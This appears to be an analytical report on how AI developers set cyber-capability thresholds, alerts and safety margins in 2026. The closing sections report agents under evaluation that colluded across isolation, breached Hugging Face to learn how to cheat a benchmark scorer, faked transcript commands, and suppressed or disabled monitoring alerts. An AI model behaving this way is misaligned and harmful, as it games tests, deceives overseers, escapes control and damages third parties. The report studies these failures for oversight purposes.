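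Anthropic used its own judgement rather than applying a cyber threshold when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release, and gave it to selected partners to use in securing important software.

A company that can act without a threshold can respond to dangers it did not foresee when it wrote its rules. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview more strictly than OpenAI's rules for High would have required. But Anthropic had published no cyber threshold that outsiders could use to predict the restriction or judge when it should end. A company under more commercial pressure could release a model with similar results without breaking any rule.

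### What the EU Code asks of a safety margin

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale cyber attacks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

A signatory has to define in advance which level of risk it accepts, usually by dividing capability into tiers. When it then decides whether a particular model's risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin. The Code sets no minimum width. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

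- The risk itself may change, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers elicited too little of the model's ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because users get around them.

The growth term and *E* in the margin formula cover the first of these, and *U* covers most of the second. The formula leaves out safeguard failures, which are the main concern for a model already past a threshold. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure should be lower, because OpenAI has further layers of protection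 and an attacker risks losing the account after a few attempts. But a developer that treated a refusal rate above 90 per cent as complete protection would leave no margin.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, describes how the company meets the Code and a similar Californian law. It covers safety margins briefly and gives one example, precautionary classification.

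That example covers errors in the assessment well, but it covers later growth only for models already close to the threshold. Heron, the hypothetical model, had a capability threshold of 80, and its test might understate its ability by up to 12 points. Its developer therefore could not rule out that a model scoring 68 or more had reached the threshold. A model that scored 67 would be released without the safeguards for severe harm. If a later version gained 15 points before the next full assessment, its real ability could be as high as 94. To cover growth as well as error, the developer would have to act at a score of 53. Precautionary classification also only switches safeguards on, so it doesn't help if they fail. OpenAI may handle both problems elsewhere in its assessments, but it doesn't explain how.

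The document defines systemic risk as including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet the upper two of the document's three cyber tiers largely repeat the framework's definitions of High and Critical. A model might plausibly contribute to a billion-dollar attack before it could contribute to one a hundred times larger. If so, a margin wide enough for the Preparedness Framework may be too narrow for the law.

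The Code requires developers to fully assess a model before putting it on the EU market, and to assess it again if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. OpenAI's examples of such grounds are further training, new uses that raise the risk, and serious incidents. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or changes in what the model can access. One of OpenAI's trigger points is the release of an updated model.

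OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Six months is long compared with recent progress, since time horizons more than double in that period at AISI's rate. The six-month deadline matters less for a company that releases a new flagship every two months, because each one needs its own assessment. It is more useful for a model that stays on the market while users find better ways to run it. The test should then be whether people can now get more out of the model, even if the developer hasn't changed it.

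### What developers have in common

The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report is dated 13 February 2026, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The report draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies, so it is a fair guide to what they were willing to call common practice.

Every member had published a framework that treated advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Several used tiered thresholds, which bring in safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable. Nearly all treated the discovery of zero-day exploits as an important marker. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to find its full ability; after adding them, to see how much they help; and as close to release as possible, to catch improvements from the last stages of training.

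The Frontier Model Forum describes a preliminary consensus that no single test can show whether a model has reached a threshold, so developers should combine several tests and examine whether the model removes the bottlenecks that hold attackers back. The Forum lists five tasks to check: planning an attack, discovering a new zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, gaining deeper access inside a system, and attacking a well-protected target without human help. It remains unclear which combination of results should count as reaching a threshold.

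The Forum also suggests that developers could decide which models need close attention by first filtering on training compute, then checking whether a new model's general capability has materially changed from that of a reference model. This saves effort, but both filters could miss the effect of specialised security training.

The report specifies neither a width for the safety margin nor an interval for retesting. Developers also had no standard method of elicitation, which makes it hard to compare results between companies. A common margin would first require such a method and common tests, because ten points on OpenAI's ranges and ten points on Google's challenges are different amounts of capability.

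### An early alert compared with precautionary classification

In the worked example with a 40-hour capability threshold, the developer can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold once it is measured at 17.8 hours. An alert that also allows for six months of growth goes off at 7.7 hours, which is about six months earlier if the doubling time is five months. A developer that needs three months to build safeguards can finish them in time if it starts at the alert, but has to delay the release if it waits for the "cannot rule out" verdict.

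Google's first cyber alert came about 17 months before it could no longer rule out that a model had reached its CCL. OpenAI's public forecast in November 2025 came less than three months before it treated a model as High, and its announcement about Astra came 27 days before the model's release. These periods show that precautionary classification leaves little time unless the developer has already started work, as OpenAI had before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. They don't show which company measured capability better, because the thresholds differ.

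False alarms are much less disruptive with an alert than with early classification. If the tests in the worked example turn out to be accurate and users add nothing to the model's capability, the developer that classifies a model at 17.8 hours will impose the full safeguards almost six months before models reach 40 hours. During that time, security researchers have to prove who they are, and some legitimate tasks fail. After a false alert, the developer has only tested more often and drawn up a plan it didn't yet need.

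If a "cannot rule out" verdict will restrict its product, a developer has a reason to search hard for evidence that rules the threshold out, or to set its canaries high. An alert has fewer consequences, so it gives developers less reason to do either, but it also provides no protection by itself. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been more dangerous than Google's tests indicated, the alert would not have required Google to add any safeguards before release, whereas precautionary classification would have.

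Early restrictions can also give a developer experience that is useful for later models. OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February 2026, which gave it half a year of experience with real users before it released a Critical model. Google gained some of the same experience when it voluntarily added safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro.

Outsiders can't easily check either method, because Google hasn't published its alert threshold and OpenAI hasn't published its canaries. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is easier to examine than Google's cards from early 2026, because it lists the result for every range scenario and compares four models on the same tests. This detail also makes mistakes visible. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved a scenario called Leaked Token according to the text, but according to the table it was GPT-5.2-Codex.

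The effects of a precautionary classification are also more visible than those of a response plan. Users notice refused requests and identity checks, and outside testers can try to break the safeguards. A response plan is an internal document, so outsiders can't tell whether it is thorough until a model reaches the threshold and needs the safeguards.

Google uses both an alert threshold and a precautionary verdict. Gemini 4 Argon received a "cannot rule out" verdict after earlier models had set off the alert. The alert gives Google time to build safeguards, and the verdict protects the public if the tests have understated what the model can do. OpenAI could add an alert by publishing a score on its cyber ranges, below the canary, at which it will begin preparing for the next level.

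## Whether the published cyber margins were justified

Whether a safety margin held doesn't settle whether it was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Suppose the models before the hypothetical model Heron never gained more than 12 points between tests. A 15-point margin would then be reasonable, even if the next model unexpectedly gained 20. If the developer had picked 15 without looking at past gains and the next model gained only five, the margin would have held by luck.

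### How much warning the developers had

A margin holds if the developer recognises a dangerous model before releasing it and has safeguards ready.

| Developer and level | First warning | First model treated as at the level | Time between | Safeguards by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber CCL | May 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro passes the alert threshold | October 2026: Gemini 4 Argon | About 17 months | Refusal training, monitoring and account enforcement; vetted defenders get access first |
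| OpenAI, High | November 2025: OpenAI forecasts that models will soon reach High | February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex | Under 3 months | Refusal training, monitoring of conversations and accounts, identity checks |
| OpenAI, Critical | February 2026: OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | August 2026: Astra | 6 months | Release safeguards in use since February; stricter controls on research systems unfinished |
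| Anthropic, no formal cyber threshold | None | April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted on its own judgement | Not applicable | Access for selected partners only |

Google had the longest warning, but a model might have reached the cyber Critical Capability Level (CCL) sooner if Google had not redefined that level four months after the alert. OpenAI's first warning was a public forecast, so it doesn't show when the company began to prepare.

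OpenAI reached its verdict on Critical almost as soon as it had the evidence. It announced on 7 August that tests "over the past few days" had led it to that verdict the night before. It had known for six months that its models might be High, but that rating doesn't show how close a model is to Critical.

After a developer notices a warning, the remaining time must cover *L*, the time it takes to build safeguards. Google had far more than the three months assumed in the worked example. OpenAI had slightly less than three months before its first High model, and released the model with safeguards in place. Six months was not enough for Critical. Eleven days after the verdict, many Astra workloads were still on hold because OpenAI's research systems did not yet meet the new security standard. The hold protected the public, but OpenAI acknowledged that meeting its new standards had caused "great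 cost and delays" to its research, some of which an earlier alert might have prevented.

### What the margin formula would have required

The margin formula sets the alert threshold by dividing the capability threshold by expected growth, by *E* for what users add later, and by *U* for test errors. The table below keeps the worked example's values of three months to build safeguards and 1.5 for both *E* and *U*. The time between tests is based on each company's practice. Google published cyber assessments about every three months, OpenAI released new models about every two months, and Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed up to six months. The last three columns show how many times lower than the capability threshold the alert would have to be.

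| Developer | Months between tests | Doubling time of 8 months | Doubling time of 4.7 months | Doubling time of 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Google | 3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 19 |

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. A developer that tested as often as Google and trusted this estimate would have set its alert at about a quarter of the threshold. With AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, it would have set the alert below a fifth, and with the rough estimate of 2.9 months for larger token budgets, at about a tenth.

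The testers' token budget can matter even more than the doubling time. If they allow only 2.5 million tokens per task, *E* rises from 1.5 to about 7, and Google's middle figure rises from 5.5 to about 25. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by the AI commentator Zvi, quotes a related argument from Noam Brown of OpenAI. Brown points out that most safety frameworks date from about 2023, before extra computation at the time of use could improve a model's answers so much. He would measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation and a very good scaffold. According to Axios, most of OpenAI's framework still dates from 2023.

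None of the three companies has published a margin that outsiders can compare with these figures. Google places its alert "marginally" earlier than the CCL. If that meant 20 per cent below the CCL, models would cover the gap in about six weeks at AISI's February rate, half the time between Google's assessments. About 17 months passed, so the real gap was probably much wider, unless the new definition moved the CCL further away. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer measured effective compute, which has no reliable conversion into task length.

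The companies also haven't promised to keep to their usual testing intervals. Google and OpenAI both tie full assessments mainly to releases. If either company improved a model internally for eight months before releasing it, the model's time horizon could more than triple before the release triggered a full assessment.

Several inputs to the formula are missing. Google hasn't published where its alert threshold or its CCL falls on any test, or the largest gain it expects between assessments. OpenAI hasn't published its canary thresholds, or how far a model's real ability might exceed its test score. Anthropic had no cyber threshold from which to measure a margin. Outsiders can therefore estimate how wide a margin should have been, but they can't estimate its actual width.

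### What forecasters expected

Developers had to set their margins before they knew how fast models would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

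On METR's tasks, most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80 per cent success to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Models reached it in April, eight months early. If the forecasts date from around August 2025, when Todd joined the forecasting panel, the progress took eight months instead of the expected 16, so the forecasters had in effect assumed a doubling time twice as long as the real one.

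In the worked example, a developer that made the same mistake would assume a doubling time of ten months instead of five and set its alert at 11.7 hours instead of 7.7. Six months after a model scored just under that alert, its successor could reach about 61 hours, above the capability threshold of 40, if test errors and later gains from users were as large as the margin allowed for.

Forecasts for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro were even further off. Todd's forecast of 23 per cent by the end of 2026 was well above the average, but models reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

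The leaders of AI companies were the main exception. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Developers therefore can't easily claim they were surprised, because a margin based on their own leaders' predictions would have allowed for more growth than occurred.

Developers had a better excuse for their margins in early 2025 than a year later. Progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends, and had corrected this by the end of 2025. Google could reasonably have made the same mistake when it published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025. When it published version 3.1 in April 2026, Peters's estimate of a five-month doubling time for cyber had been public for ten months. Yet the new version set no maximum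 interval between tests and narrowed the conditions under which Google had to reassess a later version of a model.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that they had helped to write. In February they estimated that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. A developer that had planned around the scenario would have set its alert too low and drawn up a response plan too early, but this would have done little harm.

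These forecasts are only indirect evidence about cyber margins, because they covered mathematics, coding, revenue and the use of AI at work rather than hacking. Todd's record is also small. Three of the formal forecasts fell within the stated range, and two underestimated progress. But a margin has to cover unusually fast progress, and in this period even the typical forecast fell well short of what happened.

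### The case that the margins worked

No model in the first table went on general release without extra safeguards. Google strengthened its protections for almost a year and a half after the first alert. OpenAI began preparing before it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It had done much the same for biology in June 2025, when it announced new safeguards and tests as its models approached the High threshold. If a margin is meant to keep a developer from learning only on launch day that a model is dangerous, Google's and OpenAI's margins achieved that.

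Critics can reply that the safeguards may not work. Google published no figures on how often attackers got past the protections on Gemini 3 Pro. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports a watchdog's allegation, which OpenAI denied, that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's new AI safety law. But the margin is only supposed to provide time to build safeguards. If a safeguard fails after 17 months of preparation, a wider margin would probably not have helped.

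The developers also chose caution in some important cases where they were unsure. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, and it restricted Astra more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical. Google applied the same rule to Gemini 4 Argon. These decisions burdened the companies by delaying research or restricting paying customers.

The difficulty is that each company decides for itself when the evidence is doubtful. Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its critical capability level (CCL) because the model failed every end-to-end challenge, although it solved nearly all the hard capture-the-flag ones. That judgment may well have been right, because specialists had read the transcripts and the model already had some safeguards, but a more cautious company could have called the same evidence inconclusive.

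### The case that the margins failed

The most serious complaint is that nobody outside the companies can check the margins. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reported which alert thresholds the model had reached but gave almost no detailed results. Zvi considered this much better than nothing but "rather unacceptable" for one of the most capable models available.

The same problem arose when Google released an upgraded Deep Think mode shortly before Gemini 3.1 Pro, at first without publishing any safety results for it. When critics objected, Google replied that its framework did not strictly require new results, but that it had run extra tests and would share them. The upgraded mode turned out to be a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro with even more computation, so some customers had access to the new model before the public had any safety results for it.

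Google later found that Deep Think added no danger once testers accounted for its cost. Google could also argue that if it published a pass mark, people would treat a single score as decisive, whereas its specialists weigh several kinds of evidence. People shouldn't rely on the score alone, but that is a poor reason to keep it from everyone. Google could show it to an outside auditor in confidence or publish it after replacing the test for the next model.

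Google's changes to its tests are easier to defend, because a developer needs harder challenges once models solve nearly all the old ones. But Google hasn't said whether the new CCL is higher or lower than the old one, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 17-month warning came from a wide margin and how much from a change in the threshold.

The margin was sufficient despite the rise from five end-to-end scenarios to all 12 within one generation, because the alert had been in force for more than a year and Google had already built most of the safeguards it needed. Google benefited from having set its original alert on easier challenges. If it had relied on the end-to-end set for its first warning, a model that solved five of 12 scenarios could plausibly have triggered the alert, and the next generation would then have reached the limit of the test before Google had much time to act.

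There were few outside checks. AISI and Irregular tested several of these models, and Google DeepMind devoted part of its October report on Gemini 4 Argon to independent external safety testing. These testers assess the models, but none of them decides whether the threshold is in the right place. The GovAI reviewer of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* thought Google could better justify the levels it had chosen, and recommended regular reports on the overall risk of its models, like those Anthropic has promised.

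On balance, the evidence that the margins worked is stronger than the evidence that the companies set them well. For public releases, Google's margin held, and OpenAI's held with little time to spare. Neither company has published enough to show that its margin was wide enough by design.

### A break-in during a test

Most of these margins concern what happens after a release, but in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI disclosed that month that the models had "reduced cyber refusals" so that the tests would show their full ability.

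Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their answers, so that they could cheat.

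Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked the check they were trying to fool.

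Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests.

Full compliance with OpenAI's rules for High models would not have prevented the attack, because those rules restrict releases and the model behind most of the activity was for internal use only. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary of the investigation, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. Google's framework similarly requires a full assessment before a model's first external release, which may come long after staff start using and testing it.

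The attack doesn't prove that the internal model had reached Critical. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can build exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given a high-level goal. The agents found and used unknown flaws without human direction, but in only a few systems. Whether the attack met the second condition depends on how novel it was and how well protected its targets were. The attack shows that a model nobody had classified as Critical could harm another company during a test.

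Good elicitation adds to this danger, because testers who remove a model's refusals, give it tools and let it work for a long time are running it in its most dangerous form. OpenAI later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product. It had run the evaluation without those protections and without its monitors of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

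An alert threshold based on tests isn't enough by itself, because the test that reveals a dangerous ability may also be the first time the model uses it. In that case there is no time to build safeguards after the alert, so isolation and monitoring have to be ready before the test starts. A developer could base the strength of these safeguards on the high end of a forecast of the model's ability.

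OpenAI has since adopted something close to a threshold for internal use. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it monitors all tool use. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because the rule depends on a model's capability rather than its release date, it would have covered the July evaluation.

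The incident also bears on two terms in the formula. The first studies of teams of agents showed little about how much cooperation adds to *E*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a very long run. They did not quantify the gain, and the agents were cheating on a benchmark rather than working for a criminal. Still, a developer that tests only single agents may be missing a substantial gain.

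Cyber tests can produce false records, which matters for *U*. The agents found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained such a fake. All the fakes they saw were small trials, usually meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. But such tampering can make a model look more capable than it is, and the same technique could hide what a model did.

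The investigation was narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report, although they stated that they had noted any removals important to their conclusions. Their findings are strong evidence of what the agents did, but very little evidence that the new controls are adequate, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their remit.

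The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all major AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* cites Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Such a log would help in judging safety margins because it would record how often models below a threshold cause harm anyway, which capability scores don't measure.

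### California's lawsuit and trust in company thresholds

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how it monitored and isolated experimental models, and that it broke its own internal policies.

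*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards.

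No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but OpenAI has conceded that one of its teams noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. A wider margin between capability levels would not have corrected this failure to act on a warning.

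The lawsuit is relevant to OpenAI's cyber thresholds, though it doesn't challenge where OpenAI set them, because an unpublished margin protects people only if the developer follows its own rules when nobody is watching. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give details of all the incidents. If that is accurate, a government investigation obtained a figure that the public could not have learned from a framework built around capability levels and releases.

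Outside testing can address some of this distrust. OpenAI promised, when it announced its verdict on Astra, to let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities. Such tests let outsiders measure a model themselves, but they happen at chosen moments and don't reveal what a company's agents do between them. Outsiders depend on the company's monitoring for that. In early October, as Boone reports from the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.
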